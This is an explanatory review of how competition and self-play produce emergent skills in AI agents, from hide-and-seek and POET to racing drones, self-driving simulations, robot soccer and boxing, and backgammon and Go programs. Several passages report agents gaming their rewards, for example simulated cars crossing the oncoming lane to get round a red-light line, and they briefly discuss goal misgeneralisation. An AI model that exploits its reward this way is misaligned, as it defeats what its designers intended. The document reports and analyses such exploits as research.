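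If training moves θ at a rate equal to the slope, an idealisation called gradient flow, then

dx/dt = D[x(1 − x)]²

The factor x(1 − x) enters twice. A seeker that rarely uses the ramp gets little evidence about it, and a given change in θ also has little effect on a probability that is close to zero. With D = 1, the time needed to go from one value of x to another is the difference between the values of

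F(x) = (2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) + 2 ln(x/(1 − x))

at the two points. Starting from one game in a thousand, this gives:

| Time | Games in which the seeker uses the ramp | Seeker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 501 | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 905 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,013 | 50% | 30% |
| 1,026 | 90% | 50% |

Ramp use takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 10% and only about 27 more to reach 90%. The learning rule is the same throughout, but half of the first 1,000 units pass while ramp use doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Someone watching the games would see almost no change for a long time, and then what looked like a sudden discovery.

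The wait depends heavily on the starting point. A seeker that began by using the ramp in 1% of games would reach 10% in about 95 units instead of 1,000. This may help to explain why varied layouts and well-chosen starting positions mattered so much in hide-and-seek. Dropping a habit can be just as slow. If the ramp became a liability (D = −1) after its use had reached 99.9%, the seeker would need about 1,000 units to cut its use to 90%. A habit can therefore persist after it stops being useful, which gives the other side time to exploit it.

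The exact speeds depend on the algorithm. For GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a rate of change proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the probability of a bad answer. With that exponent and the same starting point, the slow phase would last about 5 times as long as the fast one, compared with 38 times in the example. Learning is still slowest when p is near 0 or 1 and fastest when p is near 1/2, but the takeover is less abrupt.

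Real training is more complicated than this example. Using a ramp takes many actions, the hiders adapt in the meantime, and the learning algorithm has to estimate the slope from a limited number of games. At x = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 games contains one ramp attempt on average, and even a good attempt often loses. The example therefore shows that a long plateau followed by a jump needs no special explanation, but not that any particular experiment worked this way.

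### A rival that does not learn

In the example, the seeker would never have learned to use the ramp if the hiders had stayed in the open. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) tests a similar case. On a ten-lane board, four defenders at one end try to survive as long as possible against units that an attacker creates at the other end. The attacker chooses each unit's lane, speed, health, weapons and armour, and stronger units require more energy. The units then advance by fixed rules, so the attacker competes only through its designs.

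After 500 games of training, both sides had recognisable tactics. The attacker sent threats down opposite sides of the board (flanking) or put a tough unit in front of a dangerous one as a shield (tandem). The defenders spread out to cover several lanes, or converged on one lane to concentrate their fire. Hill then trained each side against an opponent that acted at random, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

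| Tactic | Both sides learn | Opponent acts at random | Both sides act at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanking (attacker) | 94.0% of games | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Tandem (attacker) | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| Spreading (defenders) | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Focusing (defenders) | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |

Game length complicates the comparison. Games lasted 83 steps on average when both sides learned, but only 14 when a trained attacker faced random defenders, so tactics had less time to appear. The shorter games probably don't explain the whole difference, because an attacker that used the tandem as often per step as when both sides learned would still show it in about three-quarters of 14-step games, if its uses were independent. For the defenders, game length biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because their games against a random attacker lasted 216 steps and gave them more time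 to spread and focus.

Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because a random opponent is both unchanging and very weak. When defenders hardly resist, plain units win, so there is no reason to shield them. Showing that the opponent has to keep learning would require training each side against a skilled but fixed opponent.

### When the opponent designs the environment

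Hill's attacker designs part of the world that the defenders have to survive in. Other systems extend this to designing mazes, obstacle courses and software faults. If an unrestricted designer earns reward whenever the learner fails, it can win easily by walling off the exit of every maze. The learner's success rate then falls to zero, and so does the variance in outcomes that it needs to learn.

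*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with a filter. POET maintains up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker. It repeatedly alters existing courses to make new ones, trains each walker on its own course, and tries out walkers on one another's courses. The filter admits a new course only if its starting walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as a solution. POET has no rival in the strict sense, because nothing earns reward when a walker falls, but the filter keeps new courses from being too easy or too hard, as a well-matched opponent would in a contest.

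POET solved courses that direct training could not. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on three of these courses, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points if they fell and there was no penalty for standing still.

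In another case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle without fully standing up. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, the upright walker replaced the shuffling one on the original flat course. After further training it scored 349, compared with 309 for the shuffling walker with the same amount of training. The shuffling gait was a local optimum on flat ground, and training on the stumps got the walker out of it. When Wang and colleagues switched off all such transfers between courses, POET solved no courses in their hardest category.

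The comparison somewhat favours POET, because the test used courses that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such after-the-fact analysis is hard to avoid when a system has no target set in advance. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original work had a limited domain and no general measure of open-ended progress.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace the filter with a second learner. In their method, PAIRED, an adversary builds a maze, and two agents called the protagonist and the antagonist both try to solve it. The adversary's reward is the difference between their returns:

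regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If solving a maze scores 1 and failing scores 0, the reward is 0 − 0 = 0 for an impossible maze and 1 − 1 = 0 for a trivial one. The adversary gains only from a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If quick solutions also score higher, the adversary is rewarded most for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes.

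Regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, which the antagonist only approximates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that, in theory, if the learner and designer reach a Nash equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the learner can solve every solvable level. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and a weak antagonist will miss mazes that are difficult but solvable.

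Dennis and colleagues tested agents on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials and another, called Maze, in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that only tried to lower their score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. The PAIRED agents still failed most of the time, but the ranking supports the argument about impossible mazes. The ranking is weaker evidence that PAIRED is better than POET, because they compared PAIRED with an approximation of POET, not the original system.

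The same principle can be applied to AI safety. An agent may learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training but not afterwards, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an adversary meant to prevent this. The adversary stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, so that the agent trains on the cases it handles worst.

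### Bugs as opponents

Language models that write software offer a recent version of the idea. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a single model insert bugs into real programs and then repair them. If s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for inserting a valid bug is

1 − 1.8s when 0 < s < 1, and −0.8 when s = 0 or s = 1

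An invalid bug receives a reward of −1. The reward is highest for bugs that the model fixes rarely but not never, which are harder than the bugs it fixes half the time, where variance is greatest. The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests built from real software problems. It also did better than a version trained on problems that people had written or curated.

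Two further experiments suggest that a fresh supply of bugs, or the practice of creating them, mattered more than the incentive to make them hard. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept generating new bugs. But when Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the reward and rewarded the model only for producing valid bugs, performance hardly changed. They suspect that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the model too little information about what makes a bug difficult.

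*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this sort of self-play yields nothing to learn from. A model made four attempts at each generated bug. All four attempts failed in 47 of 63 cases and all four succeeded in 3, so 79.4% of cases gave no learning signal. If every attempt had had an even chance of success, the expected share would have been 12.5%.

Their remedy resembles PAIRED, but a frozen second model, the teacher, replaces the antagonist. The student first trains on the teacher's repairs of bugs that the student always fails to fix and the teacher fixes at least half the time. It then practises on bugs that it sometimes fixes and the teacher fixes more often. The program that inserts bugs earns reward for producing either kind. After three rounds, the student's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 27.7% to 31.7%. Ordinary self-play reached 29.1%, and self-play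 with the teacher's demonstrations but without this selection reached 29.9%.

Repairs that the student copied are not emergent skills in the sense used here, because the teacher demonstrated them. Some of the improvement may go beyond copying. In a separate run, the student after one round solved 20 test problems, out of 688, that neither the teacher nor the original student had solved. Chance may explain some of these, since on a slightly larger set the student solved 65 problems it had failed before but failed 44 it had solved before. The gains also levelled off. When Liang and colleagues continued for more rounds, the score reached 32.0% with 101 source problems and 33.3% with 1,000, so using about ten times as many problems added only 1.3 percentage points.

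### Are arms races enough?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that arms races alone produce only limited innovation. They draw on Czarnecki and colleagues' (2020) analysis of real games, which suggests that as players of a two-player zero-sum game become very skilled, the policies still worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle. The players then keep meeting the same few problems and stop having new experiences. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues contrast this with "compounding innovation", in which each discovery makes further ones possible, as in human technology, and think it may be possible only outside two-player zero-sum games.

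They would add several other processes, each of which changes what an agent experiences:

- **Population pressure:** when successful groups grow and resources are limited, agents gain by finding food or territory that others have overlooked. One algorithm built on this idea pushes agents out of poor local optima, but competition of this kind often fails to reach outcomes that need cooperation.
- **Social relationships:** agents that recognise one another can return favours, form alliances, cheat and detect cheats, which creates contests of a different kind.
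- **Social learning:** agents copy useful behaviour. Copying spreads skills but does not create them, and where invention is costly, too many agents may copy and too few invent.
- **Major transitions:** individuals combine into a larger unit that organises cooperation and competition among its parts, as cells did in animals. The parts often become simpler as a result.
- **Cumulative culture:** language lets one generation pass on what it has learned, so the next can build on it.

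Leibo, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, was more optimistic about self-play in 2019, when he and his colleagues wrote that it seemed able to keep generating innovations in games with an enormous number of strategies, such as Go and chess. The two views are partly compatible. A game whose useful strategies narrow at the highest skill levels may still offer a great many discoveries at lower levels, and most learning agents never get close to the top. Whether a given contest will produce new skills may therefore depend less on the eventual limit than on how far the agents are from it.

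The limit may also come from the fixed world rather than from competition itself. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *MatrixWorld*, point out that a chase game without tools will never lead to tool use, however long the two sides adapt to each other. They also stress that a new challenge need not be harder. Wang and colleagues argue similarly for POET that the tasks have to change, because no amount of practice at beating an opponent at Go will teach a program to write poetry. On this view, a better designer of environments might play part of the role that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues assign to society. However, POET's designer could vary only the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of the terrain, and its agents learned only to walk.

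It therefore seems that an arms race in one fixed game will eventually run out of new skills, but it is much less certain which additions would prevent this. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that each of their mechanisms only partly succeeds when used alone. Their case for combining them rests mainly on biology and human history, where the processes acted together and nobody can remove one to see what difference it made.

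## Which skills have emerged in simulated bodies, robots and vehicles?

The hide-and-seek agents could move by applying a force to themselves. Learning is harder at first for agents with legs or rotors, because most random actions make them fall over or crash before they can compete. Designers have therefore given these agents more help, including rewards for standing up, recordings of human boxers, and penalties for flying too close to a rival. Whether a skill counts as emergent depends on this help as well as on what the agents did.

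### Creatures made of blocks

The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims staged an early contest between simulated bodies in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994). His creatures were jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. A genetic algorithm repeatedly copied the best-scoring creatures, making random changes to both their bodies and the circuits that controlled them. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and each one's score depended on how close it ended up to the cube compared with its rival.

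The score did not reward legs, arms or any particular way of moving. Some creatures evolved to crawl to the cube, some reached it with a long arm, and others pushed it away from the rival or held the rival off. Crawling did not need a contest, since Sims also evolved walking and swimming creatures that year by scoring them on speed alone. Holding off a rival is more likely to be a product of competition, because it is useful only when there is a rival.

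In *CompetEvo* (2024), agents' bodies also changed as they competed. In a race to a goal, some agents developed larger front legs and used their inertia to throw themselves forward. In sumo wrestling, some defended themselves by spreading their limbs wider. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such adaptations appear.

### Wrestlers that duck and sidestep

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) kept the bodies fixed and trained only the policies, using PPO. The bodies were a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. In sumo, an agent earned +1,000 for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and the loser got −1,000. Both got −1,000 for a draw, so they could not gain by avoiding each other. The other games were a race to opposite ends of the arena, a penalty shoot-out, and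 a game in which one agent had to cross the arena while the other tried to block it.

An agent that cannot stand will almost never win by accident, so Bansal and colleagues added an early reward for basic movement and gradually removed it. The reward at step t was

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t)R_t

where s_t is the movement reward, R_t is the result of the contest (zero until the final step), and α_t falls steadily to 0. A humanoid runner's movement reward included its forward speed, a bonus for keeping its body at standing height, and deductions for effort, hard impacts and distance from the goal. For sumo, as OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* explains, the researchers removed the term for speed and rewarded closeness to the centre of the ring. This early phase typically took up 10–15% of training.

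The agents then learned skills that neither reward specified. In the crossing game, the blocker raised its hands and its opponent eventually learned to duck. Some humanoid wrestlers used their heads to knock their opponents. In a different run, one wrestler learned to charge and the other learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The kicker in the shoot-out moved quickly left and right near the ball, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the goalkeeper. That interpretation is hard to judge from watching games, because feinting and dithering can look much the same.

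The reward encouraged other behaviours more directly. The wrestlers' stable stance began in a training phase that rewarded standing. The goalkeeper earned an extra 500 for a successful defence in which it touched the ball, and another 500 if it was still upright at the end. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic, but the bonuses also make the goalkeeper's saves weaker examples of emergence than the ducking.

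Some agents kept the movement reward throughout training. Among these, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre. The goalkeepers learned to stand but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. All of them lost by a clear margin to agents whose movement reward had faded. However, agents that never received the movement reward could not learn the games at all. The agents that kept the reward and those whose reward faded both had learning opponents, so comparing them does not show how much the opponents contributed.

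A test without an opponent gives some idea of how general the wrestlers' balance was. Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo wrestler to simulated wind, which it had never met, and compared it with an agent trained alone to walk. Under the weakest force the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179, out of a maximum of 500. Under the strongest, they lasted 123 and 95. OpenAI writes that agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately", which overstates the difference. The comparison also favours the wrestler, since staying upright under a push is what sumo trains and walking forward is not. (A wrestler that can resist wind may still lose to an opponent that merely behaves strangely, a problem for a later section.)

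### Drones that race a champion

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained 220-gram drones to race one another around a 75-metre course with seven gates. The policy learned entirely in simulation, in about 27 hours on one graphics card, and then flew real drones at up to 22 metres per second without further training.

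They used league training, in which a learner faces a varied pool of opponents. This method is also used to counter strategy cycles. Three-quarters of the time, the opponents were earlier versions of the learner. The researchers saved a version every 100 rounds of training, about 55 in all, and chose the k-th saved version with probability proportional to k^0.9. With 55 versions saved, the newest was about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest.

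For the remaining quarter, opponents came from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four were single-agent policies that had learned to fly an empty course as fast as possible. They could not observe other drones, so the learner had to cope with opponents that would never give way. The other sixteen were saved at various stages of a run in which four agents learned together.

The learning drone practiced basic flying before it competed, much as the wrestlers learned to stand before they fought. At the start of training, it could not see or hit the other drones, and the gates were twice their normal size.

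The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss national drone racing champion, who flew identical hardware. Each race lasted three laps, or 21 gates. Completion is the fraction of the race a pilot finished before crashing.

| Race | Flights by the trained policy | Its average completion | Flights by Schaepper | His average completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
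| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 12 | 92% | 4 | 58% |

The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in all but one race, in which two of them collided and he took second place. Geles and colleagues conclude that people take more risks when they fall behind, whereas the policy keeps the same safety margins. Schaepper likewise said that falling behind at the start forces a pilot onto riskier lines.

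The one-on-one result is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. Geles and colleagues themselves argue that a duel mostly tests speed, because the leading drone has little risk of hitting its only opponent. Schaepper usually trailed, so the policy's drone could usually fly much as it did alone. The races with three drones are a better test, but there were only four. The policy also received the position and velocity of every drone from a 42-camera system, while Schaepper flew by the view from his own drone.

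### What the simulated races add

Geles and colleagues also compared league training with several other methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races, using 1,000 combinations of opponents and 64 sets of starting positions for each. Single-agent policies were the fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds a lap, but they failed to finish most of their races. Agents trained only against their own earlier versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the race. League-trained agents averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion of any method.

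Single-agent policies still took the largest share of first places. They crashed often but were hard to beat when they survived, so caution was not simply a by-product of learning to win. Geles and colleagues accept that the single-agent policy may be better if only winning counts, and that league training is better if a race also rewards consistent finishing.

The claim that league training halves collisions comes from another test, in which copies of the same policy raced one another in groups of one to eight. Crash rates averaged 78% for single-agent policies and 23% for league-trained ones, a fall of 55 percentage points, or 70% in relative terms. The test is harsh on single-agent policies because their copies cannot see one another and choose the same racing line. When four of these copies raced, they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

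League-trained drones completed about 90% of the race with four in the air, the number used in training, but 56% with eight. Four drones that had instead trained together avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on different lines around the course, but when each raced copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%. They had adapted to their particular partners. League training seems to have prevented this by providing a wider range of opponents.

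### How much of the caution did the reward ask for?

Geles and colleagues write that their policies became safe "without explicit safety constraints". This is true in the sense that nothing prevented a drone from making a dangerous move. But the reward did penalise both closeness and collisions. At each step it was

r = progress − turning − proximity + rank

The progress term paid 1 for every metre gained towards the next gate, and the turning term was a small charge for rotating fast. The proximity term applied only when another drone was within 0.2 metres. It was

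(0.01v + 1)e^(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1)

where v is speed in metres per second and d is the distance to the nearest drone in metres. A collision between drones also cost about 0.01v + 1, and nine times out of ten it ended the episode.

At 15 metres per second, with 50 decisions a second, a drone gains about 0.3 metres per step and so earns about 0.3. The proximity penalties at that speed are:

| Distance to nearest drone | Penalty per step | Compared with progress reward |
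|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 15 cm | 0.035 | 12% |
| 12 cm | 0.28 | 95% |
| 10 cm (contact) | 1.15 | 383% |

The penalty is therefore tiny until the drones are almost touching, so it can't directly explain why a drone would give way from a metre or more behind. The future reward lost by crashing probably explains more. The discount factor in training was 0.985, so a long stretch of future progress is worth about 0.3/(1 − 0.985) = 20. If a collision ends the episode, the drone loses most of this and also incurs the penalty of 1.15. A drone would therefore have had a strong reason to avoid collisions even without any penalty for them.

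This rewarded the drones for avoiding collisions but left them to discover how. For example, the reward did not specify when to yield or which side to pass on. Geles and colleagues examined the value function during a real overtaking manoeuvre and found low values near other drones' current positions and in the space ahead of them, where they were about to fly. This suggests that the agents had learned to anticipate the other drones' movements, although the policy, not the value function, controls the drones.

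They also varied the coefficient on speed in the proximity and collision penalties. With higher values, the drones flew more slowly and safely. But both formulas also include a constant 1, so changing the coefficient never removed the penalties, and the experiment could not show how cautious the drones would have been without them.

The evidence for blocking is weaker. Geles and colleagues state that agents learned to block opponents, but do not report how often they did so. The reward also gave agents little incentive to block. In a four-drone race, each place gained added 0.0025 to the reward per step. With the same discounting, holding a place indefinitely added about 0.17 in total, the same as 17 centimetres of progress. A block that slowed the drone noticeably would therefore have lost more reward than it gained. Some apparent blocks may just be a leader flying the fastest line, which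 the drones behind would also tend to follow.

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones learned to race in pairs with a sparse reward, which gives feedback only on results. Drones trained this way won an average of 91% of their simulated head-to-head races, the highest rate of the four methods tested. Adding a reward for competition to a detailed step-by-step reward did not help and often led to more defeats. When agents trained alone, the sparse reward seldom did better than the detailed one, so the benefit seems to have come from combining the sparse reward with an opponent. This suggests that agile racing does not need a detailed reward, but it does not show how four drones would learn to avoid one another.

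Designers sometimes add terms to the reward to get rid of an emergent skill. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of simulated drones to catch another in a net. The fleeing drone quickly learned to fly close to the walls, which the pursuers avoided because the penalty for going out of bounds was 30, three times the reward for a catch. Gavin and Bronz wanted agile flight in the open, so they penalised the fleeing drone for approaching the walls. In their tests, it was confined to a central space with about 5% of the arena's volume. They also gave neither side a reward when the other crashed, to discourage agents from forcing crashes.

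### Cars that learn to merge

Drivers compete for space, and self-play can train simulated drivers even though traffic is not a zero-sum game, since two drivers who collide both lose. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) put up to 150 simulated road users on a map, all controlled by one neural network, and gave each its own destination. The agents saw no examples of human driving. A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

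Agents earned reward for reaching their goals, avoiding collisions, and staying centred and aligned in their lanes. They lost reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too sharply. The weight on each term varied between agents, so some drove cautiously while a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent had access only to its own weights, so it had to cope with neighbours whose driving style it could not observe directly.

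Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rewarded agents for staying in lane but not for taking turns to merge. They tested merging with an obstruction that forced several lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, agents drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, only those in the right-hand lanes got through. Merging appeared at about 5 billion steps, although agents in the leftmost lane usually still failed, and after 100 billion every agent got through reliably. Agents also learned to make three-point turns, to pass a stopped vehicle, and to drive round the block when traffic made turning difficult.

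The trained policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In a separate simulation where every driver was a copy of the policy, set to prioritise safety, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This is hard to compare with human crash rates because the drivers were identical and there were no real sensors or roads. *SHRED* (2026), which describes another self-play traffic system, adds that all the road users, including pedestrians, moved according to the same model of vehicle dynamics.

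In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to repeat this work and showed more clearly which traffic rules emerge and which do not. They trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and built several scenarios to test the network, which had about a tenth as many parameters as the original and far less driving experience. The reward included no term for yielding at a junction or stopping for a pedestrian.

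- **Turning from the correct lane:** in 128 scenarios where the car started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning in all but one.
- **Giving way at junctions:** in 63 scenarios where two cars were on course to collide, none did. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the other car was supposed to. Hiding the stop line from the agents changed the outcome in only one scenario.
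- **Pedestrian crossings:** the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of cases. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it let them pass in 85%, usually by driving behind them instead of stopping.

The agents learned to avoid each other without learning the convention human drivers use. This works if every driver has learned the same way, but it may endanger a human driver who expects a car at a stop line to wait.

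Sisask and colleagues also found an exploit. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars went round the line by using the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because the researchers' definition of a violation differed from the benchmark's. The original system had very few violations, although the researchers believe it treated traffic lights in much the same way.

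It is less clear whether the original reward penalised running stop signs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that it did, but Sisask and colleagues found the paper's statements on this contradictory. Stopping was not emergent if there was a penalty, but if there was none, it is unclear why the original agents learned to stop and the Tartu agents did not.

One remedy is to add a little human driving data to self-play, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares different mixtures. With 100 training maps, policies trained by self-play alone had at-fault collisions in 29% of tests against rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 17%, while self-play on 50,000 maps without human data reached 4%. Human data can therefore make up for some missing variety in training, though in this comparison adding many more maps reduced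 collisions further.

### Robots that play soccer and box

Real legged robots add another difficulty because a bad policy can break them. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a 51-centimetre humanoid with 20 joints to play one-against-one soccer. They first trained one policy to get up from the ground, using key poses from a hand-programmed routine, and another to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A new policy then played against earlier versions of itself, imitating the first two policies until it did well enough to continue without them.

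The reward included terms for moving forward and interacting with the ball. It also rewarded an upright posture and penalised strain on the knees, because early policies made the robot lean forward and break its gears. Under the final policy, the robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 under its standard controller. It also turned about four times as fast, because it had learned to spin on the corner of one foot.

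The tactics are better examples of what an opponent adds. In ten trials, Haarnoja and colleagues gave the ball to a stationary opponent, and each time the robot moved between the ball and its own goal before approaching the ball. In ten control trials with the opponent elsewhere, it went straight to the ball. No reward term specified the defensive position, although conceding a goal was penalized. The robot also took about 30 short steps when approaching an opponent with the ball, compared with 20 longer ones when the ball was free. The researchers could not tell why short steps helped.

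The researchers also trained agents without the pre-trained skills. When the reward depended only on goals, agents never learned to stand. Instead, they learned to roll to the ball and knock it into the goal with a leg. When the researchers restored the rewards for movement and the penalty for lying on the ground, agents learned to get up but then stood still.

In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) supplied much more of the movement in advance. They trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to box, starting from motion-capture recordings of people. One policy learned to reproduce the recorded movements. A second network compressed them into 32-number codes, each of which produces a movement resembling something in the recordings. When two robots then competed, their policies chose codes instead of controlling each joint.

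Before competing, the agents practised striking an opponent that stood still, with an additional reward for moving like the recordings. They then learned by a form of self-play in which each policy trains against a mixture of its opponent's current and average past behaviour. Yin and colleagues measured the share of attempted punches that landed hard enough to count:

| Training | Punches landed |
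|---|---|
| Full method | 68.5% |
| Without the reward for human-like style | 49.0% |
| Practice against a stationary opponent only | 21.0% |
| Control of individual joints, without movement codes | 14.2% |
| Self-play without the practice stage | 5.0% |

The difference between the first and third rows suggests that the robots learned a good deal from facing an opponent that fights back. The last two rows show that competition helped little until the robots could already move and strike. Yin and colleagues report that tactics such as slipping a punch and countering emerged. But the movements came from human boxers, so what most likely emerged is the robots' ability to choose and time them. Yin and colleagues judged the manoeuvres by eye, and the landing rate does not show which ones the robots used.

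### Comparing what designers supplied

| Agents | What designers supplied | Behaviour without its own reward | Evidence for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block creatures | A score for being closer to the cube | Reaching, holding off a rival | Selected examples |
| Wrestlers | Early rewards for standing and moving | Ducking, sidestepping | Watching games |
| Racing drones | Rewards for progress and rank; penalties for closeness and collisions | Yielding, anticipating | Crash rates and value functions |
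| Cars | Rewards for lane-keeping and goals; penalties for collisions and red lights | Merging, settling who goes first | Test scenarios |
| Soccer robots | Two pre-trained skills and movement rewards | Blocking shots, adapting footwork | Trials with and without a threatening opponent |
| Boxing robots | Human movements and practice against a still target | Choosing and timing punches | Landing rates, watching bouts |

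Sims needed to supply the least help because evolution could change the creatures' bodies. A creature that could not walk might still win by growing a longer arm. Designers who used fixed humanoid bodies found that competition alone led to failure or to rolling on the floor. Better algorithms or more training might reduce the help required, but these experiments do not support the idea that competition is enough by itself.

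The best candidates for emergence are mostly ways of responding to another agent, such as getting between the ball and the goal or settling who merges first. Competition plausibly contributes most to these skills, because the right place to stand depends on what the opponent does, whereas designers can reward standing upright without knowing who the opponent will be. The soccer trials support this most directly, since the robot behaved differently when the researchers moved the opponent. Nobody has reported a comparable test for the wrestlers' feints or the drones' blocking.

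The published skills also leave out behaviours that researchers removed during development. Haarnoja and colleagues trained their robots to stop rolling, and Gavin and Bronz trained their agents to stop flying along the walls. Both behaviours had been good responses to the contest as the reward defined it. A list of the skills in finished systems therefore tends to make competition look better aligned with its designers' intentions than it was during development.

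## What new strategies have game-playing systems found?

People have played backgammon, chess and Go for centuries and have recorded much of what they learned, so researchers can compare a program's play with human knowledge. There is no such record for racing drones or simulated wrestlers. Everything a program learns by self-play is new to the program, but only some of it is new to people. In several of the best-known cases, people knew of the move but thought it was inferior until a program's results changed their minds.

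### An opening that backgammon players abandoned

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an early example of a program that changed how experts play backgammon. TD-Gammon used a neural network to estimate the likely result of a position and chose the move with the best estimate. During self-play, it used each new estimate to correct its estimates for earlier positions, and then used the final result to correct them all. The only reward was the outcome of the game, with a win counting double if the loser had not yet removed any pieces.

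The first versions of TD-Gammon received only the positions of the pieces as input. Within a few thousand games, they learned to hit exposed enemy pieces, protect their own and build points, which are spaces the opponent cannot land on. These were rediscoveries of skills taught in backgammon books. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played at a strong intermediate level.

A later version of TD-Gammon changed how experts opened the game. For about 30 years, nearly all experts who started with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a piece to a valuable point where the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured using it to "split" the two pieces furthest from home. The former world champion Bill Robertie published this analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting, and it spread after they did well in tournaments. Tesauro reports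 that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. A rollout can be misleading if the program misplays the resulting positions, since the same program plays both sides. Tesauro thinks this seldom matters in practice, and the tournament results provide some independent support. Any player could see that splitting was an option, so TD-Gammon mainly changed experts' opinion of an existing move.

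The versions of TD-Gammon that influenced experts received extra inputs that Tesauro had designed by hand for an earlier program, such as the strength of a blockade. A system that relies partly on human knowledge can therefore still find strategies that are new to people.

### Go sequences found and replaced

AlphaGo Zero had much less help. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules, the position of the stones and a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its network proposed moves and predicted the winner. A search procedure then explored the consequences of the proposals, using 1,600 simulations per move, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training minimised

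l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, p is the network's move probabilities, and π is the move probabilities after search. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The first two terms train the network to predict results correctly and to propose the moves that search would choose. Better proposals make the next search stronger. The program learned moves from its own search, without anyone demonstrating them.

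After 3 hours of training the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. By 19 hours its games showed the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. At 47 hours the joseki (standard corner sequence) it played most often was also common among professionals, but the program later found and preferred a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

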